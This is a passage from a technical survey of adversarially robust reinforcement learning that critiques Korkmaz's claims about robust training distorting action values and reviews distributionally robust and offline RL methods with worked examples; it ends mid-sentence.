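The largest gains depended heavily on settings. On Walker2d, CAR-PPO with PGD had a lowest return of 4303 with $\lambda=100$, but 1098 with $\lambda=10$ and 1362 with $\lambda=1000$, close to WocaR-RL's 1064. The weighting may not explain these differences. If the losses in a batch differ by about 6, a $\lambda$ of 100 gives the worst step only 6 per cent more weight than the best, which is nearly a plain average. Much of the spread could come from variation between training runs. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported a medium performer because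 of this variation, but they also chose the search method, $\lambda$ and the weight of the robust loss separately for each robot.

High returns under attack don't show that the learned values are accurate, since an agent only needs to give the right action the highest estimated value.

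## What robust training does to learned action values

An agent that always takes its highest-valued action can be robust even if its value estimates for every other action are badly wrong. Korkmaz argued in 2026 that robust training makes agents overestimate the value of the preferred action and rank the others in the wrong order. The evidence comes from two small problems with linear value functions and experiments on three Atari games.

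Such errors matter when someone uses the values for more than picking the top action. WocaR-RL's critic takes a minimum over all the actions an adversary could induce, and CARRL compares lower bounds for every action. Inflated values also raise certified bounds. For example, if a policy's actual return is 10 and the network values it at 13, a correctly calculated lower bound of 11 on the network's output is still higher than the actual return.

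### Exact values with a fragile ranking

Korkmaz calls a value function $\epsilon$-invariant if its top action in each state stays the same for every observation within $\epsilon$ of that state. The first problem has two states at a distance of 1 from each other, with these optimal values:

| | Action $a_1$ | Action $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_1$ | $\epsilon/10$ | 0 |
| State $s_2$ | 0.8 | 1 |

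If the value function is linear in the observation, its values at the two states fix its values everywhere on the line between them. At a fraction $\xi$ of the way from $s_1$ to $s_2$, they are

$$Q(\xi,a_1)=\frac{\epsilon}{10}+\Big(0.8-\frac{\epsilon}{10}\Big)\xi,\qquad Q(\xi,a_2)=\xi$$

The two action values are equal at $\xi=\epsilon/(2+\epsilon)$, which is less than $\epsilon$ away from $s_1$. An adversary can therefore push the observation past this point and make the agent prefer the wrong action. No linear function that matches the optimal values in both states is $\epsilon$-invariant.

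Korkmaz then changes the two values at $s_1$ to 0.8 and 0.7. The highest-valued action now does not change until a third of the way from $s_1$ to $s_2$, so the function is invariant for every $\epsilon$ below 0.1, the range Korkmaz considers. It still ranks the correct action highest in both states, but it overestimates the best value at $s_1$ by a factor of $0.8/(\epsilon/10)=8/\epsilon$, which is 160 for $\epsilon=0.05$.

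Robustness doesn't require an error of that size, or an overestimate at all. The last row of the following table, which is not in Korkmaz's paper, lowers the second action's value by 0.006 and leaves everything else exact:

| Values at $s_1$, for $\epsilon=0.05$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Distance at which the preference flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.005 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Korkmaz's invariant function | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.333 |
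| Second action lowered | 0.005 | −0.006 | 0.052 |

If the values at $s_2$ are exact, a linear function is invariant at $s_1$ when its value for $a_1$ exceeds its value for the other action by more than $0.2\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, about 0.0105 here. The true difference is 0.005, so the function has to exaggerate it, either by raising the value of $a_1$ or by lowering the value of the other action.

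Even this small error is due to linearity. Let $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(\xi-0.05)/0.95$, which stays at zero until the observation is 0.05 away from $s_1$. The function

$$Q(\xi,a_1)=0.005+0.795\,u,\qquad Q(\xi,a_2)=u$$

is exact in both states and invariant for $\epsilon=0.05$, and a network needs only one ReLU unit to represent it. Korkmaz describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as inherent, but the theorem establishes it only for linear functions.

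The theorem is also compatible with Li and colleagues' claim that robustness need not reduce nominal performance. Their claim is about the reward a policy earns, while Korkmaz's is about the accuracy of its action values. All three functions in the table pick the right action at the true states, so they earn the same reward when nothing disturbs the agent.

### A lower loss with two actions in the wrong order

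The second problem concerns the SA-DQN regulariser, which penalises states where another action's value is close to that of the preferred action. The problem has two states and three actions, and every action leads to the other state. In each state, the best action is worth 1, the second-best $\delta$ and the third $\eta$, with $\delta>\eta$. The second-best action is the same in both states, and the best action in each state is the third-best in the other.

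Korkmaz uses a linear value function that can represent these values exactly, then multiplies the parameters of the two actions that trade places by $1+\lambda$ and those of the remaining action by $1-\lambda$. This raises the best value to $1+\lambda$, changes the second-best from $\delta$ to $(1-\lambda)\delta$, and changes the third from $\eta$ to $(1+\lambda)\eta$. The two lesser actions swap places if

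$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}>\frac{\delta}{\eta}$$

When $\delta=0.50$, $\eta=0.49$ and $\lambda=0.015$, the best value rises from 1 to 1.015, the second-best falls from 0.50 to 0.4925, and the third rises from 0.49 to 0.4974. This puts the second and third actions in the wrong order, but an agent would lose very little by following it, because their original values differ by only 0.01.

The proof in Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* allows any $\lambda$ up to 1/4, so larger swaps are possible. With $\lambda=0.24$, actions worth 0.50 and 0.35 receive values of 0.38 and 0.434. This requires much greater distortion, since the best value also rises to 1.24.

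The theorem says that a function with inflated and reordered values can have a lower total loss than the exact one. The small swap confirms it. The table uses $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ and adds, in its last column, a function that Korkmaz doesn't consider:

| | Exact values | Korkmaz's swap | Order kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 1 | 1.015 | 1.015 |
| Second-best action | 0.50 | 0.4925 | 0.4925 |
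| Third action | 0.49 | 0.4974 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Regulariser, both states | −0.7172 | −0.7482 | −0.7605 |
| Total loss | −0.7172 | −0.7480 | −0.7601 |

The swapped values have a lower loss than the exact ones because the regulariser falls by much more than the Bellman error rises. But the function in the last column has an even lower loss and ranks all three actions correctly. So the fact that a misordered function has a low loss doesn't show that training will produce one. Whether it does depends on where training starts, what data it uses and which other functions have even lower losses.

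Korkmaz's theorem gives the regulariser a weight of 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues used weights between 0.005 and 0.02 for their Atari agents. At 0.02, the small swap still has a lower loss than the exact values, but the swap of 0.50 and 0.35 doesn't, so larger ranking errors would need another cause.

One possible cause is a lack of data on the lower-valued actions. The Bellman error in the theorem counts all three actions equally, but a real agent updates only the value of the action it took. If an agent explores in 1 per cent of steps and chooses among 18 actions at random, it explores any particular action about once in 1,800 steps. The regulariser compares all the actions in every state sampled in training, so it can lower the value of the highest-valued alternative many times before the agent tries that action again and corrects its value.

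### What clipping changes

Korkmaz's theorem leaves out the clip that stops Zhang and colleagues' regulariser from rewarding leads larger than $c$. In the three-action problem, the exact values give the best action a lead of about 0.36 under every allowed observation. If $c$ were below that, the clipped regulariser would have the same value for all three functions in the table, and the exact values would have the lowest total loss.

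Even with clipping, the regulariser would push the learned values away from the exact ones in the two-state problem. With exact values and $\epsilon=0.05$, an allowed observation puts the wrong action ahead by about 0.005, so the regulariser keeps pushing until the right action leads by $c$. Clipping therefore protects the values only in states where one action is clearly best.

The clip also limits how far errors can build up. Suppose that an unclipped regulariser holds the preferred action's value 0.01 above its Bellman target in every state. The target includes the next state's value, which is also too high, so the total error $d$ satisfies

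$$d=0.01+0.99\,d,\qquad d=1$$

A push of 0.01 per update thus makes every preferred action's value too high by 1. Loose bounds cause a similar drift in WocaR-RL's critic, but in the opposite direction. With the clip, the push stops once the lead reaches $c$, and ordinary updates then shrink the remaining error. Overestimation could persist if the agent often visits states with nearly tied action values.

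### Forcing the agent to take another action

The Atari experiments test the ranking directly. The value $Q(s,a)$ predicts the return if the agent takes $a$ once and then goes back to its highest-valued actions. A tester can make the agent do this and measure how much score it loses. If the values rank the actions correctly, the agent should lose less score on average by taking the second-ranked action than by taking the lowest-ranked one.

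Korkmaz forces the action ranked $i$-th in a randomly chosen fraction $\Omega$ of the states in an episode and lets the agent choose freely in the others. The relative loss of score is

$$P_i(\Omega)=\frac{\text{normal score}-\text{score with forced actions}}{\text{normal score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

If the lowest possible score is 0, an agent that normally scores 1,000 but scores 600 under the forced actions has a loss of 0.4. Repeating the test for different fractions gives a performance-drop curve, and the area under it is the average loss over all fractions from 0 to 1.

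The standard agents used Double DQN. The robust agents came from SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN, which Korkmaz calls ORP, for "optimal robust policy". The following areas compare the standard agents with one kind of robust agent, apparently SA-DQN, since separate plots cover the other two methods:

| Game | Second-ranked action, robust | Second-ranked action, standard | Lowest-ranked action, robust | Lowest-ranked action, standard |
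|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.247 | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.241 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the robust agent lost more from its second-ranked action than from its lowest-ranked one. The standard agent lost more from its lowest-ranked action in BankHeist and RoadRunner, as expected. In Freeway, its two areas differ by only 0.009, within the measurement error, so there is little evidence that it ranked these actions correctly either.

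Korkmaz reports similar results for the other two methods. In RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent lost far more performance than the standard agent when forced to take its second-ranked action, and less when forced to take its lowest-ranked one. The CAR-DQN agent showed the same pattern.

The theorem doesn't explain these results very well. It is about the unclipped SA-DQN regulariser, which rewards a wider lead, and CAR-DQN's loss contains no such reward. If both methods misorder the lesser actions, they may share another cause. For example, both limit how much the network's output can change around each state, which could blur the differences between actions that the agent seldom takes. Korkmaz's experiments don't test this possibility.

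### Reading the curves

Comparing two actions of the same agent gives stronger evidence about the accuracy of its values than comparing different agents. A second-ranked action can cause a large loss even if its value is exactly right. On a narrow bridge, for example, stepping forward may be the only safe move, so even an agent with accurate values will lose a lot when forced to do anything else. Korkmaz takes the robust agents' larger losses from second-ranked actions as a sign that their values are less accurate, but two agents that visit different states can have different losses even if both have accurate values.

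If an agent's action values are correct, its second-ranked action is at least as good as its lowest-ranked one in every state. Forcing the agent to take the second-ranked action for a single step should therefore reduce average return no more than forcing the lowest-ranked one. If it reduces return more, the agent must have ranked the two actions wrongly in at least some states.

That reasoning is exact only when a single step is forced. Suppose an agent can drive straight to its destination, wait for one step, or take a detour that adds three steps. The correct ranking is driving straight, waiting, then the detour. But if a tester forces the second-ranked action at every step, the agent waits forever and earns nothing, whereas forcing the lowest-ranked action still gets it to its destination. The areas average over all fractions, including those where the agent repeats the same forced choice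 many times.

Only the start of each curve, where forced actions are rare, tests the action values as they are defined. Korkmaz reports one comparison in which forcing the robust agent's lowest-ranked action lowered performance less than forcing its second-ranked action, at every fraction of forced actions. Repeated forcing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal.

Scores also differ from the quantity that the network learns. Zhang and colleagues clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 and discounted later rewards with $\gamma=0.99$. With clipping, an action that earns 1,000 points at once has the same immediate reward as one that earns 10. A network could therefore rank actions correctly by clipped, discounted reward but wrongly by score. The standard agents would have the same problem if they trained with the same clipping, so this mismatch is a weak explanation for the difference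 between the two kinds of agent.

Korkmaz concludes that the robust agents give random values to the actions they don't prefer. If the values were random, taking the second-ranked action would hurt performance as much on average as taking the lowest-ranked one. In BankHeist, the areas are 0.449 for the second-ranked action and 0.311 for the lowest-ranked, with standard errors of about 0.01, so the order looks reversed rather than random. The regulariser alone doesn't explain a reversal, because it lowers the value of whichever non-preferred action is highest. That would bring the values of these actions closer together and make their order random.

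A reversed order of action values could mislead someone testing the agent. Oikarinen and colleagues compute their greedy worst-case score by assuming that the adversary induces the action the network rates lowest. For the robust agent in BankHeist, the second-ranked action did more damage on average than the lowest-ranked one. An attack that relies on the agent's values could therefore miss the most harmful action and give an optimistic estimate of the worst case.

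### Values that look too high

In Korkmaz's experiments, robust agents, including those trained with RADIAL, assigned higher values to their preferred actions than standard agents with similar scores did. Korkmaz concludes from this that robust training causes overestimation.

The conclusion is plausible, but similar scores don't imply similar discounted returns. Suppose two agents each collect ten rewards of 1 in an episode. One collects them in the first ten steps, and the other collects one every 100 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the correct values at the start are about 9.6 and 0.6, although both agents score 10. A robust agent that earned its rewards sooner would correctly have higher values. Reward clipping can widen the difference, because agents can reach the same score with different numbers of rewards.

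Comparing two agents' values also doesn't show whether either agent's values are correct. If the standard agent's values were too low, the robust agent's values could be higher and still correct. This is not the most likely explanation here, because Double DQN tends to overestimate. But only a comparison with measured discounted returns, like the one by Nagarajan and colleagues, would show directly whether the values of SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN agents are too high, and by how much.

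Overestimation and misordering are separate errors. If every action's value is off by the same amount, the ranking stays intact, so the error matters only when the values are used to predict reward or calculate a certified bound. The ranking can also be wrong when values are not overestimated on average, for example if two lesser actions' values are swapped while the best action's value is exact.

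### The 2021 experiment

Korkmaz first reported the forced-action test in 2021, in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*. The experiment compared robustly trained SA-DQN agents with standard Double DQN agents, forcing only the second-ranked action and averaging over 10 episodes. The robust agents lost more. In BankHeist, the standard agent's loss never exceeded 0.55, even when Korkmaz changed a large share of its actions.

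At that point overestimation was only a hypothesis. Korkmaz suggested that robust training puts more emphasis on keeping the top action ranked first than on computing its value accurately, and that this could inflate the values. The 2026 paper added the two theorems, the plots of the agents' values, the tests with the lowest-ranked action and the two other training methods.

The later paper repeats the figure of 0.55 for BankHeist, so the two experiments may share data. Even if they don't, both come from the same researcher, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. An average over 10 episodes also gives little information about how much results vary between training runs. Results varied widely between runs in other tests of robust agents, such as those by Liu and colleagues on simulated robots.

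In the extended version of their paper, Li and colleagues cite Korkmaz's later work on sensitivity as evidence that robust agents remain vulnerable, but they don't examine whether the agents' lower action values are accurate. Wang and colleagues warn that an extra robustness loss can inflate values, which supports part of the concern.

### A wider action gap

The action gap in a state is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values:

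$$G(Q,s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\max_{a\neq a^*}Q(s,a)$$

where $a^*$ is the preferred action. A wide gap makes a choice stable. If each estimate is within 0.1 of the truth and the true gap is more than 0.2, the right action always comes out on top. Earlier researchers proposed that learning a wider gap would also reduce overestimation.

Korkmaz found wider gaps between action values in robustly trained agents than in standard ones, and higher values for the preferred action. Korkmaz measured the gaps on normalised values because the two kinds of agent learned values on different scales. Korkmaz takes these findings as evidence against the earlier proposal and argues that training should widen the gap only if the other actions stay in the right order.

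The two-state problem shows why a wide gap can be misleading. The true gap at $s_1$ is 0.005, but Korkmaz's invariant function has a gap of 0.1. The wider gap makes the preference harder to overturn, but it overstates the loss from taking the other action by a factor of 20. A tester who read the gap as a safety margin would conclude that a mistake there is serious, even though it loses very little value.

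The wider gaps also complicate the forced-action results. A wider gap means a larger predicted loss of reward from taking the second-ranked action, and the robust agents did lose more reward when forced to take it. In that respect, the experiment detected no error in their values in either direction. The main evidence of inaccuracy is still the order of the second-ranked and lowest-ranked actions.

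An upper limit on the gap would also not be enough to keep the order. In the three-action problem, the gap is about 0.518 for the swapped function and 0.5225 for the correctly ordered one, so a limit between these values would exclude the correct order and allow the wrong one. To preserve the ranking, a training method would need information about the lesser actions, for example from trying them more often.

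### Changes outside the perturbation set

Robust training covers only a particular set of disturbances. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested SA-DQN, RADIAL and standard agents on ordinary changes to the screen, such as blur or a rotation of a few degrees. An attacker could make these changes without knowing anything about the agent's network.

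The table shows the relative loss of score, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a total collapse, with identical settings for all agents in each game:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
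| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Most of these changes ruined every agent's score, so they can't show which agent was more robust. The clearest difference was in BankHeist, where blurring the screen barely affected the robustly trained SA-DQN agent but ruined the standard agent's score. Shifts and changes of perspective, which the table leaves out, reduced every agent's score by at least 98.9 per cent.

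Korkmaz then varied the strength of the changes and found that the standard agents did better over wide ranges. In one case, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness caused an almost total loss of performance for a robust agent and a negligible one for a standard agent. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, even the smallest of these changes is about three times the 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues used in training. The result shows that robustness within the perturbation set can fail to carry over to a mild change just outside it. It doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' certificates, which cover only changes of up to 1/255.

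Another experiment asks which parts of the screen an agent is most sensitive to. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculates for each visited state the gradient $g_i$ along which the agent's preference for its current action weakens fastest. The gradients from $n$ states form the matrix

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction that the gradients have most in common, and it can be displayed as an image. For standard agents in Pong, the image highlighted the area where the paddle moves. For SA-DQN agents, the sensitive pixels were in different places and formed separate, concentrated patches.

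The size of the gradient also varied more from state to state in the robust agents, in both RoadRunner and Freeway. Korkmaz describes these jumps as extreme instability, but the plots show standardised gradients, so the absolute size of the gradients isn't visible. An agent whose gradient size is usually 0.1 and occasionally 0.5 has larger relative jumps than one whose gradient size stays between 1 and 1.2, yet it is less sensitive in every state. An adversary that can choose when to attack would benefit from the jumps only if they were large in absolute terms.

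Neither experiment measures whether the values of lower-ranked actions are correct. An agent's performance on rotated screens does not establish whether it ranks its actions correctly on normal ones. Korkmaz presents errors in the action values as a reason for poor generalisation, but no experiment changes one while holding the other fixed.

### Claims about reasoning and human decisions

Korkmaz draws much wider conclusions from these results. "Counterfactual" values are the values of actions the agent doesn't take, and Korkmaz describes an agent that ranks them correctly as having an inherent ability for counterfactual reasoning. On this view, robust training destroys an ability that agents need to reason and generalise.

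Korkmaz bases the comparison with humans on a 2016 brain-scan study by Klein-Flügge and colleagues, in which a brain region encoded the values of both chosen and unchosen options, and these values predicted people's decisions. Standard agents also assign values to actions they don't choose, so Korkmaz calls them aligned with human decision-making and robust agents misaligned. "Alignment" here means resemblance to how people value their options, whereas in AI safety it usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers intend.

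The experiments measured only how much score DQN-type agents lost in three Atari games when forced to take actions they had ranked lower. They included no reasoning task and no comparison with human players. A robust agent still has a value for every action, but the tests give reason to doubt the accuracy of those values. In Freeway, the standard agent did little better than the robust one at telling its second-ranked action from its lowest-ranked one. The results don't extend to the PPO agents in the robot experiments, which usually learn a value for each state rather than for each action.

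### Keeping robustness out of the value network

If the robustness loss distorts the values, it can be applied to a different network. According to Li and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues proposed this in 2019. A Q-network learns values in the ordinary way, and a separate policy network learns to imitate the Q-network's choices under attack, so robust training changes only the policy network. CAMP, a smoothing method from Wang and colleagues, separates these two tasks in a similar way.

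The separation keeps the robustness loss from affecting the values, but the agent can still perform poorly. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the imitation agents scored 32.9 on Freeway without an attack and 32.5 with one, better than SA-DQN's 30 under attack. But on BankHeist they scored only 239 without an attack, compared with 1,308 for an ordinary DQN, and on RoadRunner an attack reduced their score from 12,107 to 5,753. The imitation agents also faced a weaker attack, with four gradient steps instead of ten.

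These scores don't show whether the separate Q-networks ranked the suboptimal actions correctly. A forced-action test could check this by selecting some actions according to the Q-network's ranking and letting the policy network choose the rest. The Q-values would then have to predict the policy network's returns, even though the policy network may not always choose the action the Q-network ranks highest.

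## Uncertain dynamics: pessimism with fixed data, optimism while exploring

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, and the adversary decides where the agent's actions lead. The agent usually learns in a nominal environment, such as a simulator, and optimizes for the worst environment within a set distance of it. With limited data, the agent is also uncertain about the nominal environment itself. It should assume the worst about what it doesn't know if it can't collect more data, but when it can, it often learns faster by assuming the best.

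### The worst-case backup

The robust Bellman operator for uncertain dynamics is

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{rob}}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the next-state distributions $p$ that the adversary may choose after action $a$ in state $s$. With altered observations, the minimum was over actions that a false report could induce. Here the agent sees $s'$ correctly, so it still picks the best next action.

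*Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) lets the adversary choose any distribution within total variation distance $\rho$ of the nominal one, so the adversary can move up to $\rho$ of the probability from some next states to others. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to states with values 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal average is 6.8. With $\rho=0.1$, the adversary moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, and the average falls to 5.8. With $\gamma=0.9$, the ordinary backup is $1+0.9\times6.8=7.12$ and the robust one is 6.22.

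A learning agent has samples from the nominal environment, not from the adversary's. Mandal and colleagues therefore use an equivalent formula that contains only a nominal average:

$$\min_{p}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]=\rho\min_{s'}V(s')+\max_\lambda\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_0}\big[\min(V(s'),\lambda)\big]-\rho\lambda\Big\}$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal distribution and $\lambda$ caps the value of good outcomes. In the example, $\lambda=10$ gives $6.8-1=5.8$, the correct answer, while $\lambda=6$ gives only 4.2. A badly chosen cap can only make the result too low, so this error is conservative.

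Sampling can still make the estimate too high. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability and $\rho=0.1$, so the worst-case average is 4. If the agent computes the worst-case average around a single sampled next state, it gets 9 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 4.5 on average. Mandal and colleagues avoid this by learning the caps gradually from many samples, with larger steps for the caps than for the values.

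### When fitting undoes the contraction

Like the worst-case operator for altered observations, the exact operator is a contraction, so repeated updates converge. With linear function approximation, the agent must also project each result, replacing it with the closest function it can represent, usually by least squares. Projection can enlarge the differences that the exact update shrinks, and the combined update is not known to converge for every $\gamma$.

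A small example shows how an adversary can cause divergence. Two states have estimated values $\theta$ and $2\theta$, but their true values are 0 because there are no rewards. From both states, the nominal environment leads to each state with probability 0.5, so both have the same target $c$. The data contain both states equally often, so the least-squares fit is $\theta=0.6c$. Under the nominal dynamics, $c=0.99\times1.5\,\theta$, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.891 and the estimates approach 0.

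If the adversary can now move half of the probability and $\theta$ starts at $-1$, the second state has the lower estimate, so the adversary always sends the agent there. The target becomes $0.99\times2\theta$, and each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.188. After 20 rounds the estimates are about −31 and −63. The data match the nominal dynamics, but the backup uses the adversary's dynamics, so the fit gives the states the wrong weights.

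Earlier proofs avoided the problem by requiring a small discount factor. In this example, any $\gamma$ below 0.83 would restore convergence, but in practice $\gamma$ usually needs to be close to 1.

Mandal and colleagues remove that restriction. Their algorithm freezes a copy of the value function, fits new values to the copy's robust targets, and only then replaces the copy. It also clips all values to the range from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which contains every possible return when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let $E$ be the largest error that projection and clipping can add to one exact backup, and let $e_t$ be the largest value error after round $t$. If each fit is otherwise exact,

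$$e_{t+1}\le\gamma e_t+E,\qquad\text{so eventually}\qquad e\le\frac{E}{1-\gamma}$$

The exact operator still provides the contraction, and the error from projection becomes a separate term, which can be large. In the two-state example, clipping stops the divergence, but the estimates settle at −59.4 and −100 instead of 0. $E$ is 39.6, so the bound on the value error is 3,960, although no clipped estimate can be off by more than 200.

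For the policy the agent derives from these values, the error term grows to $2\gamma E/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is informative only if $E$ is below about 0.01. The theorem also requires the data-collecting policy to keep visiting every state and action, and it includes another error term for the caps, which are also linear functions.

Apart from these approximation errors, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. It must also find the lowest value over all states in every outer round, which takes a lot of computation in a large problem.

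That minimum over all states also makes the adversary unrealistically strong. With probability $\rho$, it can send the agent to the worst state, even if the action could never lead there. Liu and Xu warn in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that sets containing such impossible transitions lead to conservative policies.

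### Two allowances for a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded experience. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make one allowance for the adversary and another for the lack of data. Their method, P2MPO, first fits a model of the nominal dynamics and builds a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ of models that fit the data almost as well. It then evaluates each policy by

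$$J(\pi)=\inf_{P\in\hat{\mathcal{P}}}\;\inf_{\tilde P\in\Phi(P)}V^\pi(s_1;\tilde P)$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $\Phi(P)$ contains the dynamics that the adversary can create when the nominal model is $P$. P2MPO chooses the policy with the highest $J$.

For example, an action earns 10 if it succeeds. Its true nominal probability of success is 0.8, the confidence region runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and the adversary can lower the probability by 0.1. The doubly pessimistic value is 6, while the true worst-case value is 7. With more data, the region narrows and the estimate rises towards 7, but the adversary's 0.1 reduction remains.

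This caution limits how much data the method needs. Write $W(\pi)$ for the true worst-case value of a policy, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the one that P2MPO chooses. If the true model is in the confidence region, $J(\pi)\le W(\pi)$ for every policy, and therefore

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi)\;\le\;W(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;W(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)$$

The second step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest $J$. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the method underestimates the best policy's value, so the data need to be informative only about that policy. Having little data on a bad policy can't lead the method to overestimate its value and choose it.

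Blanchet and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_h(n,\delta)}$$

for episodes of $H$ steps. $\mathrm{Err}_h$ is the squared error of the models' worst-case backups at step $h$, averaged over the data. In their examples it shrinks like $1/n$ with the number $n$ of recorded episodes, so the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

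The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. For each state and action, the frequency with which $\pi^*$ would visit it is divided by its frequency in the data, and the squared ratio is averaged over the data. $C$ is the largest such average over all steps and all dynamics the adversary may create. If the data contain two situations in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\pi^*$ visits them in the same proportions, the average is 1. If the adversary can make $\pi^*$ visit them equally often, $C$ rises to about 2.8. If the adversary can push $\pi^*$ into a situation that the data lack, $C$ is infinite. Data from a dry road may therefore be insufficient even when they show perfect driving, because they lack the skids that the best policy would face on ice.

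The guarantee can require a lot of data. For a tabular problem with 20 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and $C=2.8$, the bound falls below the highest possible return only after about 440,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This figure is for an adversary whose changes are measured by total variation. When Blanchet and colleagues measure them by KL divergence, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with $H$.

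Liu and Xu object that P2MPO is impractical because it relies on solving its nested optimisation exactly. Their method, DRPVI, assumes that every next-state distribution is a mixture of $d$ basic distributions, and that the adversary disturbs each of these separately. It works backwards from the last step, estimating the robust Q-value and subtracting a penalty for scarce data. If each action corresponds to one basic distribution and the regression's stabilising constant is 1, the penalty for action $i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_i+1}$, where $n_i$ is the number of recorded examples of that action. An action with 3 examples then gets five times the penalty of one with 99.

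A second version weights the data by their variance and has a smaller error bound when the adversary is strong. The adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step, so each backup multiplies differences between future values by $1-\rho$. If rewards differ by at most 1, the range $D$ of robust values satisfies $D\le1+(1-\rho)D$, so $D\le1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, robust values differ by at most 5, even in an episode of 1,000 steps. Values with a smaller range are easier to estimate, and Liu and Xu's error bound improves from order $dH^2/\sqrt n$ to $dH\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt n$.

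The Bellman target in robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), from 2022, includes an allowance for the adversary but none for missing data. Blanchet and colleagues note that RFQI's guarantee requires data covering every policy, not just the best one. The *RobustRLlib* implementation refits the caps $\lambda$ for each batch of data. It also keeps the agent's actions close to recorded ones, which builds some caution about missing data into the policy.

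### A lower bound that leaves out the adversary

Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, has only the other allowance. In a table, one version of its update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)-\alpha\Big[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi(a|s)}-1\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ is the ordinary Bellman operator for policy $\pi$, $\hat\pi(a|s)$ is the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which the action was $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the data contain action $b$ 90 per cent of the time and $a$ 10 per cent, while the policy chooses them equally often. With $\alpha=1$, the correction raises the value of $b$ by 0.44 and lowers that of $a$ by 4. The policy's average value falls by 1.78.

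The correction never raises the policy's average, so a large enough $\alpha$ makes the estimate a lower bound on the policy's nominal value despite sampling errors. The estimate may still exceed the worst-case value. Policy A from the opening example had a nominal value of 10 and a worst-case value of 6, so an estimate of 8 would be conservative about its nominal value but optimistic about its worst case.

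Caution about data can even make an agent vulnerable to altered observations. Suppose that in state $s_1$, action $a$ is worth 10 and $b$ is worth 0, while in a nearby state $s_2$ both are worth 9. If $b$ is the action taken in 90 per cent of the data from $s_2$, the most common version of Conservative Q-Learning, with $\alpha=1$, estimates the value of $b$ there at about 9.1 and that of $a$ at about 7.8. The agent then picks $b$ in $s_2$, which loses no reward without an attack. But an adversary that reports $s_2$ when the true state is $s_1$ can make the agent take $b$ where it is worth 0. An agent that always chose $a$ would earn just as much without the attack and would be unaffected by it.

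### RORL's smoothing and ensemble penalty

RORL, an offline method from 2022, is designed to prevent such sudden changes of preference by adding three terms to an actor-critic algorithm. The first penalises changes in the policy within a small distance of each recorded state, and the second does the same for the action values. In the example, a policy that must act the same way in $s_1$ and $s_2$ will learn to choose $a$ in both, since $b$ is disastrous in $s_1$.

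Smoothing alone could spread an overestimate to neighbouring states that the data lack. The third term therefore lowers the values there when an ensemble of critics disagrees. For an altered state $\hat s$ and the policy's action $\hat a$ in it, the target for critic $i$ is

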